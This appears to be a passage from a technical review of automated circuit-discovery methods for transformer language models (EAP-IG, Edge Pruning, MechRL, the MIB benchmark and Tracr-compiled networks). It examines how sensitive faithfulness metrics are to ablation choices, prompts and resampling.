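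EAP can miss important edges where the loss is flat. Suppose an edge carries a single number z, and the loss is 1 − z when z is below 1 and 0 otherwise. If z is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1. But a small change at z = 2 doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0. The same problem rules out KL divergence as the loss. On the original prompt, the model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and every gradient is 0.

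*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) dealt with this by using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Its version, EAP-IG, creates each point by blending the prompts' token vectors in a different proportion, and usually uses five points. In the invented case, these are z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in z, −2, gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

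Hanna and colleagues then measured how faithful the resulting circuits were, whereas earlier comparisons of this kind had mostly measured overlap with hand-found circuits. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, aiming for circuits that had 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Some heads in those circuits had no incoming edges, so they received nothing from the original prompt, and removing them left the smaller circuits empty. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP. On gift sentences, though, EAP-IG's faithfulness stalled at about 0.6 when it used the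 logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

They also ran circuits on one another's tasks. One circuit completed phrases like "diamonds, and other" with the name of the category, and another named the country that a capital belongs to. Of all the nodes that appeared in either circuit, 58% appeared in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. No measure of overlap could predict both results, because overlap is the same in either direction. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks. When circuits partly overlap, one can share most of its nodes with a known circuit and still lack the few edges the task requires.

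### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC judges each edge given the deletions so far, and EAP judges each edge as if all the others were intact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjust all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and attach to each edge a number m between 0 and 1, called a mask. The edge then carries

m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (corrupted value).

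At 1 the edge works normally, and at 0 it is fully ablated. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the masks to minimise

KL divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the circuit's sparsity (the fraction of edges removed) and t is a target that rises during training. The procedure also adjusts the two λ weights as it goes, so that the circuit keeps close to the target. At the end it rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 are the circuit.

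Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on prompts that the search had not used, which most earlier studies did not do. On gift sentences with varied templates, with 200 prompts to learn from and 96.6% of the edges removed, Edge Pruning's circuit had the lowest KL divergence, at 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's and 3.47 for EAP's. Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69. Edge Pruning took about 46 minutes, ACDC more than five hours and EAP 21 seconds.

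Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave worked examples, each with more than 99.96% of the edges removed. On instruction prompts, the circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. Although their accuracy was similar, the circuit and the full model gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts.

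At 99.96% sparsity, a circuit in CodeLlama-13B would keep about 1,550 of the model's 3,872,820 edges, while one in GPT-2 small would keep 13. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a fixed percentage leaves far more to interpret in a larger model. The two CodeLlama-13B circuits have 1,041 and 1,464 edges. If someone could work out the purpose of an edge in ten minutes (an invented and probably optimistic rate), the smaller circuit would take more than four working weeks. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that fully interpreting circuits of this size remains challenging.

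The methods can also be combined. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used EAP to discard the least promising edges and then applied Edge Pruning to the rest. On gift sentences this cut the running time by 46% with little change in faithfulness. Keeping many edges in the first step mattered because EAP alone gave the S-Inhibition Heads low scores and lost some of them at high sparsity. Those heads affect the output mostly through the Name Movers, which may be why a method that scores edges separately gives them low scores.

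### Rewarding an agent for small circuits

*MechRL* is a recent example of the same objective in a different form. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest, and at each step it can cut some of them or stop. Its reward is the change in

w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is the 3,000 it started with, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is now a target for faithfulness. The weights w and λ set the value of sparsity and the penalty for missing the target.

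As an invented example, let w be 1, λ be 10 and the target be 0.90, and suppose the circuit's faithfulness is 0.92. Cutting 30 edges adds 30/3,000, or 0.01, to the reward. If faithfulness falls to 0.91, there is no penalty. If it falls to 0.89, the penalty is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, and the net reward is −0.09. Faithfulness above the target adds nothing to the reward, so once the target is met, the agent gains only by making the circuit smaller.

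After training on twelve tasks, the agent could find circuits for seven new tasks without further training, although brief extra training improved most of these circuits. A new search for each task still gave smaller circuits. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The agent's results for the last two tasks include the extra training.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL's agent |
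|---|---|---|---|
| Gift sentences | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |

These circuits are all faithful by the same measure, but for gift sentences one method leaves people five times as much to interpret as another. To check its agent, *MechRL* counts how many of the components people had already identified appear in the agent's circuits. The circuits included 7 of 7 for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This check works only for tasks that someone has already analysed.

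### What the MIB benchmark scores

The field had many methods and needed a common test, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits in four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using gift sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

Mueller and colleagues did not want the choice of threshold to decide which method wins. They therefore ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. From this curve they take two scores:

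- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it favours methods that find the components which help with the task.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where circuit and model perform equally. Lower is better, and a method does well only if it also finds components that work against the right answer.

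An additional small model, trained to contain a known circuit, allows researchers to check the edges directly. EAP-IG did best overall, and another algorithm that learns masks, as Edge Pruning does, was close behind. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7.

The scores combine faithfulness with size, but they give very little weight to circuits small enough for a person to read. Each percentage point of edges counts equally towards the area, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015. That is at least as good as the best result for gift sentences in GPT-2 small, 0.02. In that model, 1% is about 325 edges, so a method could match the best score without producing any faithful circuit of 325 edges or fewer.

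The unit used to measure circuit size also matters. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, which Mueller and colleagues say is likely why methods that select whole nodes scored poorly. But a reader might well find 20 attention heads easier to follow than 300 edges.

The benchmark's other track comes closer to testing an explanation. Someone writes down a simple algorithm that the model might use, and a method searches for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. Researchers then change that variable in both the algorithm and the model and check whether the outputs still agree. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues supposed that the models keep track of whether to carry a one. The results were at chance for one model and only slightly encouraging for another, so the models may not add that way. This kind of test can show that an explanation is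 wrong, but a person has to supply the explanation, and the results do not affect the scores for finding circuits.

A public benchmark influences what people work on. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, the successful entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Both approaches are sensible ways to raise a faithfulness score and may make circuits more reliable, but neither is meant to make circuits easier to explain.

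### Why interpretability is not in the objective

Interpretability is a goal of this work, but the automated methods do not optimise for it. Wang and colleagues included it in their definition of a circuit, but it does not appear in ACDC's rule, Edge Pruning's loss, MechRL's reward or MIB's scores. Hanna and colleagues later left it out of the definition too, describing a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model on a task. As a result, the search also ends differently. ACDC stops when it has tested the last edge, whereas researchers working by hand stopped when they were satisfied with their explanation.

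Researchers mostly acknowledge that automated search leaves interpretation to people. *MechRL* states that it automates the search but not the interpretation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for assigning explanations to the components. Syed and colleagues list as a limitation that their metrics do not precisely capture "meaningful human understanding". They add that comparing a circuit with one people found earlier does not help on tasks that nobody understands yet, where automation would be most useful.

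The main obstacle to optimising interpretability automatically is that nobody has a formula for understanding. A search needs a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times, and Edge Pruning also requires a measure of how that score changes when a mask changes slightly. No person could rate circuits at that pace. The search also produces only a list of edges, with no account of what they do, so someone would have to write and check an explanation of each candidate circuit before a rating could mean much.

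Any such measure would also depend on the reader. Someone who knows what an induction head does can understand a circuit that would baffle a newcomer. Even an expert may need information that the search has left out. For example, one head in the docstring circuit has two roles. The researchers who worked by hand could tell them apart because they treated each position in the text separately. Conmy and colleagues did not separate the positions, to save computing time, and they point out that nobody could work out the two roles from ACDC's output alone.

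Circuit size is easy for an automated search to optimise. A computer can count edges instantly, everyone gets the same answer, and a sparsity penalty is simple to add to a loss. Measuring size also doesn't require a person to inspect the circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that earlier tests of minimality required someone to analyse the circuit by hand, and they present their size-based version as more general. It is plausible that smaller circuits are easier to understand, but testing this requires experiments with people, which a later section covers.

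Researchers sometimes treat the link between smaller circuits and interpretability as established. Hanna and colleagues expect larger circuits to be less interpretable, which is reasonable, but they did not test it. Gu and colleagues go further and describe Edge Pruning's circuits as "both smaller and more interpretable" than earlier ones, citing Bhaskar and colleagues, who measured the number of edges, the match with the model and the performance on the task, but not interpretability.

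### The case for finding the circuit first

Automated search is usually defended as a starting point for explanation. Mueller and colleagues argue that locating a mechanism and confirming its causal role is a central aim of at least part of many interpretability projects. A researcher cannot examine 3.9 million edges but could conceivably work through 1,041. In the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), David Atkinson considers the ACDC algorithm's results relatively poor. He thinks its value lies more in the idea that researchers can automate the search and check it against known circuits.

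Some evidence suggests that automated search helps people explain model behaviour. Conmy and colleagues describe researchers who used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she". From the circuit, the researchers identified token positions they had not expected to matter, then confirmed the pathway by running the model without ablations. On the docstring task, ACDC found a head that the original researchers had added only later to improve their circuit's performance, and showed where it fitted in the circuit.

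Other questions can be answered by locating a circuit without explaining how it works. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether CodeLlama-13B evaluates expressions in the same way when it is given instructions as when it is given examples. The circuits for the two kinds of prompt shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. With only those shared edges, the model answered 72.5% of instruction prompts correctly. This is decent evidence for a common mechanism, though nobody knows what it is.

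*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* scores every edge by importance instead of selecting a subgraph. It compares these scores across different kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model. The important edges differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, which suggested that the model had not learned that order makes no difference in addition. Consistent with this, its accuracy varied with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

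The defence is weaker when the aim is to explain how the model gets its answer. A search can then help only if it returns the right parts, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation. People also still have to explain what the circuit does. Bhaskar and colleagues began to do this for their CodeLlama circuit by examining one small region, and arrived at a conjecture.

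## How stable faithfulness scores are in trained models

Search algorithms use faithfulness scores to decide which edges to keep, and researchers use them to compare circuits. Both uses assume the score depends mainly on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this on three circuits that people had found in trained models. They kept each circuit fixed, changed details of the measurement that had seemed unimportant, and often got very different scores.

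### Six choices in every ablation

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation as a combination of six choices:

- **Granularity:** what counts as a node, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron.
- **Component:** whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output.
- **Value:** whether to substitute zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or the value the model computes after someone adds random noise to the token vectors.
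- **Token positions:** whether to treat all positions alike or to keep a component only at the positions where the circuit uses it.
- **Direction:** whether to start from the original prompt and corrupt parts of the computation, or start from an altered prompt and restore parts.
- **Set:** whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

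Some of these choices affect how strict the test is. To test whether a circuit is enough for a task, we could run the original prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit, which forces the relevant information to travel through the circuit. Or we could run an altered prompt and restore the circuit's components to the values they had on the original prompt. The second test is looser, because the restored information can also leave those components along edges outside the circuit.

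### The 87% measured in other ways

Wang and colleagues specified the edges and token positions of their indirect-object circuit, but tested it by ablating whole heads. With mean ablation, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit in several other ways.

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
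| Use values from another prompt instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than for the other order |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The test that used edges and specific token positions, which was closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

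Testing edges can also lower the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on the ablation value. ACDC had found these circuits using values from altered prompts, and with those values they recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Their accuracy fell to between 14% and 68% with mean ablation, and with zero ablation the circuits in the larger models were close to chance.

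Scores for the other two circuits that Miller and colleagues tested also depended on the method. Under edge ablation, the docstring circuit scored much better with mean values than with values from another prompt. Its score was low when they kept only the token positions in the published description, which suggests that much of the circuit's computation happens at other positions.

The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Ablating it with values from another prompt reduced its accuracy to 0%, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which supplied a wrong answer. The researchers who studied this circuit wanted only to locate where the recall happens, so its low score does not count against their hypothesis.

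More recent circuits show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits with values from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third. The sensitivity seems to increase with the proportion of edges ablated, which is a problem for researchers looking for small circuits.

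### Averages and single prompts

The last row of the table above concerns only arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took a percentage:

score = 100 × mean(D_C) / mean(D_M),

where D_C and D_M are the logit differences of the circuit and the full model on one prompt. The alternative is to calculate 100 × D_C / D_M for each prompt and average the results.

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5), or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. The second prompt has little influence when averaging comes first, but it dominates the average of the percentages. Averaging first is still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness this way, after subtracting the fully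 ablated baseline.

Both calculations can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on both prompts, while the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both calculations give 100%, even though the circuit is far too confident on the first prompt and has no preference on the second. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit whose scores vary this much may have been selected partly because its errors balance, so they recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

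Their faithfulness scores for the indirect-object circuit varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

The most extreme scores are probably less alarming than they look. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a score they call unfaithfulness:

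U = |1 − Q_C / Q_M|,

where Q_M is how much the full model's output measure changes between the altered and the original prompt, and Q_C is the same for the circuit. A perfect circuit has U = 0. If Q_M is 0.01 and Q_C is 0.21, U is 20. If Q_M is 0.8 and Q_C is 0.4, U is only 0.5, even though the gap between circuit and model is twice as large. (These numbers are invented.)

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and another small model. Prompts with extreme unfaithfulness usually had a Q_M near zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The problem persisted even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, U was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 for some larger circuits. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of variation largely benign and advise against using U to compare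 circuits across prompts.

Their explanation accounts for tiny denominators but not for errors that cancel. Averaging each prompt's absolute or squared gap avoids both problems, and Shi and colleagues measure faithfulness this way.

### Is patching too lenient?

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that most faithfulness tests are too easy, mainly because ablating with means or with values from other prompts leaves much of the original information in place. They measured how similar the vectors on each edge were before and after ablation, where 1 means the same direction. On gift sentences, the average similarity was 0.943 for mean ablation, 0.996 for values from an altered prompt, and 0.597 for values from a completely different sentence.

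They therefore set everything outside the circuit to zero, which they call "pruning", and measure how often the circuit gets the task right. They call this accuracy "functional faithfulness". They prefer it to the logit difference, because outliers can distort the average, and to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, because that penalises a circuit for changes unrelated to the task.

Yu and colleagues compared ACDC with their own method, DiscoGP, which learns which edges to keep and sets the others to zero. All the circuits below contained 2.4% to 3.2% of GPT-2 small's edges.

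| Task | Accuracy of ACDC's circuit | Accuracy of DiscoGP's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| Gift sentences | 51.6% | 100% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 96.6% |

On gift sentences, ACDC's circuit did about as well as choosing between the two names at random. But the test favours DiscoGP, which selected its edges to work when everything else is set to zero, while ACDC selected edges to work when everything else carries values from an altered prompt. The result therefore shows that ACDC's circuits rely on those values, not that they lack the parts that choose between the names. Removing ACDC's gift-sentence circuit also reduced the rest of the model to 50.6% accuracy, so by that test the circuit left out little.

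The similarity figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two gift sentences that differ only in their names should have very similar internal vectors, but the small remaining difference can still contain all the information about the names.

Patching avoids replacing activations with zero, a value that Wang and colleagues and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) criticize as arbitrary. Miller and colleagues add that using means or values from other prompts keeps the model closer to its normal activity and lets researchers study one task without also explaining general language processing.

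A high faithfulness score under zero ablation can be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares a circuit with other sets of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One comparison set had the highest faithfulness on several languages when the heads outside it were zeroed, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper attributes this either to redundancy or to zeroing the other heads having removed interference.

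Still, patching can give an incomplete circuit a good score. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) includes a task in which a model has to use a variable's name from earlier in some code. The original and altered prompts in each pair use the same name, so patching supplies the name even if the circuit lacks the part that copies it. In early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to more complete ones.

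The disagreement is partly about what the task includes. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that determines both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be, and mean ablation for finding one that determines only which name. Consistent with this, DiscoGP's gift-sentence circuit kept every MLP and more of the early attention heads than ACDC's did.

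### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced the single score with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. They set three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. They allowed a tolerance of 10 percentage points around 50%.
- **Independence:** once they knock out the circuit, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
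- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a random path they had added for comparison.

Four of the six circuits tested came from trained models, and the other two came from models that researchers had compiled from known programs. One of the four was an induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. For example, it should predict "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

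| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, but the result of that test depends only on which score is higher, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail, while the circuit that alternated between 8 and 0 in the earlier example would pass because it beats the model exactly half the time. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if there is no significant evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit.

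The four circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. All but the docstring circuit also passed this test when the random circuits could include any part of the model.

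Even these comparisons depend on the type of ablation. As mentioned earlier, knocking out the indirect-object circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. The same happened with the greater-than circuit, but the effect disappeared with zero ablation.

### New samples and new settings

The circuit can also change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts and should come with a measure of uncertainty. They measured the effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. With EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

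They then created 100 datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran EAP-IG on each and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit.

The index averaged 0.561 across the models and tasks that Méloux and colleagues tested. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The circuits were more stable with newly generated prompts (0.790) or paraphrased ones (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise affects which edges are selected more than it affects the general mechanism.

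Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their faithfulness gave little reason to prefer either.

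These results may overstate the instability for better circuits. None of the Llama circuits in this comparison had more than 33 edges, and on gift sentences they gave a different answer from the model at least 69% of the time. Some of the instability may come from circuits that are too small to do the task. The searches also picked edges from roughly the same small part of the model. Across 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, but only seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

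Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Some circuits come close to or exceed this. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, repeated its circuit search with three random seeds and different sets of prompts. At each size, the circuits were equally faithful, and their Jaccard indices were generally between 0.8 and 1.

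A better search method can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in what an edge carries. Wu and colleagues divide that change into steps and multiply each step by the gradient at that point. Their circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

Two circuits with low overlap may still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports repeated circuit searches on common and rare words. In the largest model, the Jaccard indices between circuits were below 0.4. But edges selected for only one group of words improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group.

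### New versions of the same task

Wu and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt affects which circuit a search returns. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the two groups' circuits. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a single circuit for every phrasing of a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

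Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested directly whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. They varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each version with EAP-IG, and ran it on the others. They counted a failure only when the drop in faithfulness was larger than expected from sampling noise. The table shows how many pairs of versions had each outcome across three models.

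| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In the entity-binding task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose faithfulness score was 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list, but 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Researchers who tested only questions about the first object could have reported 0.93 as the circuit's score for the whole task.

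The overlap between two circuits predicted little about whether they transferred here. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for the seven pairs in which neither did. Those seven pairs are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task, because when only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's.

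Searching on more varied prompts can raise the score without solving this problem. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each specialised circuit scored on its own task. Almost all of its edges were also in one or both of the specialised circuits. A high score on varied prompts can therefore come from several mechanisms that the search combined into one graph, and anyone explaining that graph as a single algorithm would be misled.

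Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but only four of these showed a clear matching pattern in faithfulness. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

### What a faithfulness score means

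A faithfulness score depends on the prompts and the ablation as well as the circuit. For example, Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit on sentences from 15 templates, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit's average logit difference was 87% of the full model's. A different score measured with other prompts or another ablation may be just as correct.

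Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit by edges if its description lists edges, and at specific token positions if it lists those. The choice of ablation value depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. In compiled models, they found that even which circuit is correct can depend on this choice. A circuit that scores 0.90 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.85 in another, unless both papers used the same prompts, ablation and formula.

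Even under matching conditions, a high faithfulness score does not show how much the intact model depends on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore also reports a score for the effect of removing the circuit. This score is 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the components under study.

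## Tests against circuits known in advance

Researchers can test a search method more directly by running it on a network whose circuit they already know and counting the edges it gets right. Conmy and colleagues treat this as a classification problem in which the search labels each edge as inside or outside the circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the search returns. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it returns.

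An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the search's threshold changes. The area under the curve is 1 if the search ranks every correct edge above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

A search can have a large area under the ROC curve and still return many wrong edges. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, 20 of which form the known circuit, and a search returns 30 edges, 16 of them correct. Almost half of the returned edges are wrong, but the true-positive rate is 80%. The false-positive rate is only 1.4%, because it divides the 14 wrong edges by the 980 edges outside the circuit.

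### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly match those of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from several positions becomes an attention head. The compiler sets the weights without training, so the network carries out the program by construction.

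One of their programs gives, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x":

1. Mark each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input y, x, z, x, w, the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. In the compiled network, one MLP does step 1 and one attention head does steps 2 and 3. Another head and another MLP do nothing and are there only because the layers have a fixed format. The marks and the proportions each have their own dimension in the residual stream, so a person can read them directly.

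### Two right answers for one network

Miller and colleagues used this network, which they call X-Proportion, to ask whether a set of prompts is enough to determine the correct circuit. Only four edges could belong to the circuit.

| Edge | What the network uses from it | Needed under zero ablation? | Needed under resampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | Which token is at each position | Yes | Yes |
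| MLP to head | The marks | Yes | Yes |
| Head to output | The proportions | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | The positions | Yes | No |

The input is again y, x, z, x, w, and the altered input is z, w, w, y, x. Resampling the edge from the MLP to the head replaces the marks with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, so the network clearly needs that edge.

The head uses the edge from the input only for token positions, which it needs to select earlier tokens. Both inputs have five tokens in positions 1 to 5, so resampling this edge leaves the positions and the output unchanged. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the head can no longer select the earlier tokens. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

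This difference explains some puzzling results. Conmy and colleagues counted the positional edge as part of the correct circuit. When ACDC searched with values from altered inputs, the area under its curve was 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200, far worse than chance, on a compiled network that reverses lists. With zero ablation, it was 1.000 on both. They noted that a search misses components that depend only on position unless the altered inputs also have randomised positions.

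Miller and colleagues kept resampling and instead changed which edges counted as correct, including only those that resampling makes necessary. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did subnetwork probing (SP), which learns a mask for each node, and head importance scoring, which ranks nodes using gradients. Miller and colleagues had to adapt SP and head importance scoring to score edges. The earlier versions selected nodes and kept every edge between them, which wrongly includes an edge when both of its nodes matter but the connection between them does not.

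The whole X-Proportion program has three steps, and nobody disputes how it works. The only open question is whether supplying the positions is part of the task. A search can therefore score lower because it correctly finds the circuit for a different definition of the task from the one behind the reference circuit. This could easily go unnoticed in a network with no known program.

Compiled networks are also unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and their features do not overlap. Lindner and colleagues warn that a search method might exploit these properties, and they regard success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method could also fail on compiled networks because it relies on properties that only trained networks have. RASP also cannot express components that make some next tokens more likely and others less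 likely, as the Name Movers in GPT-2 small do.

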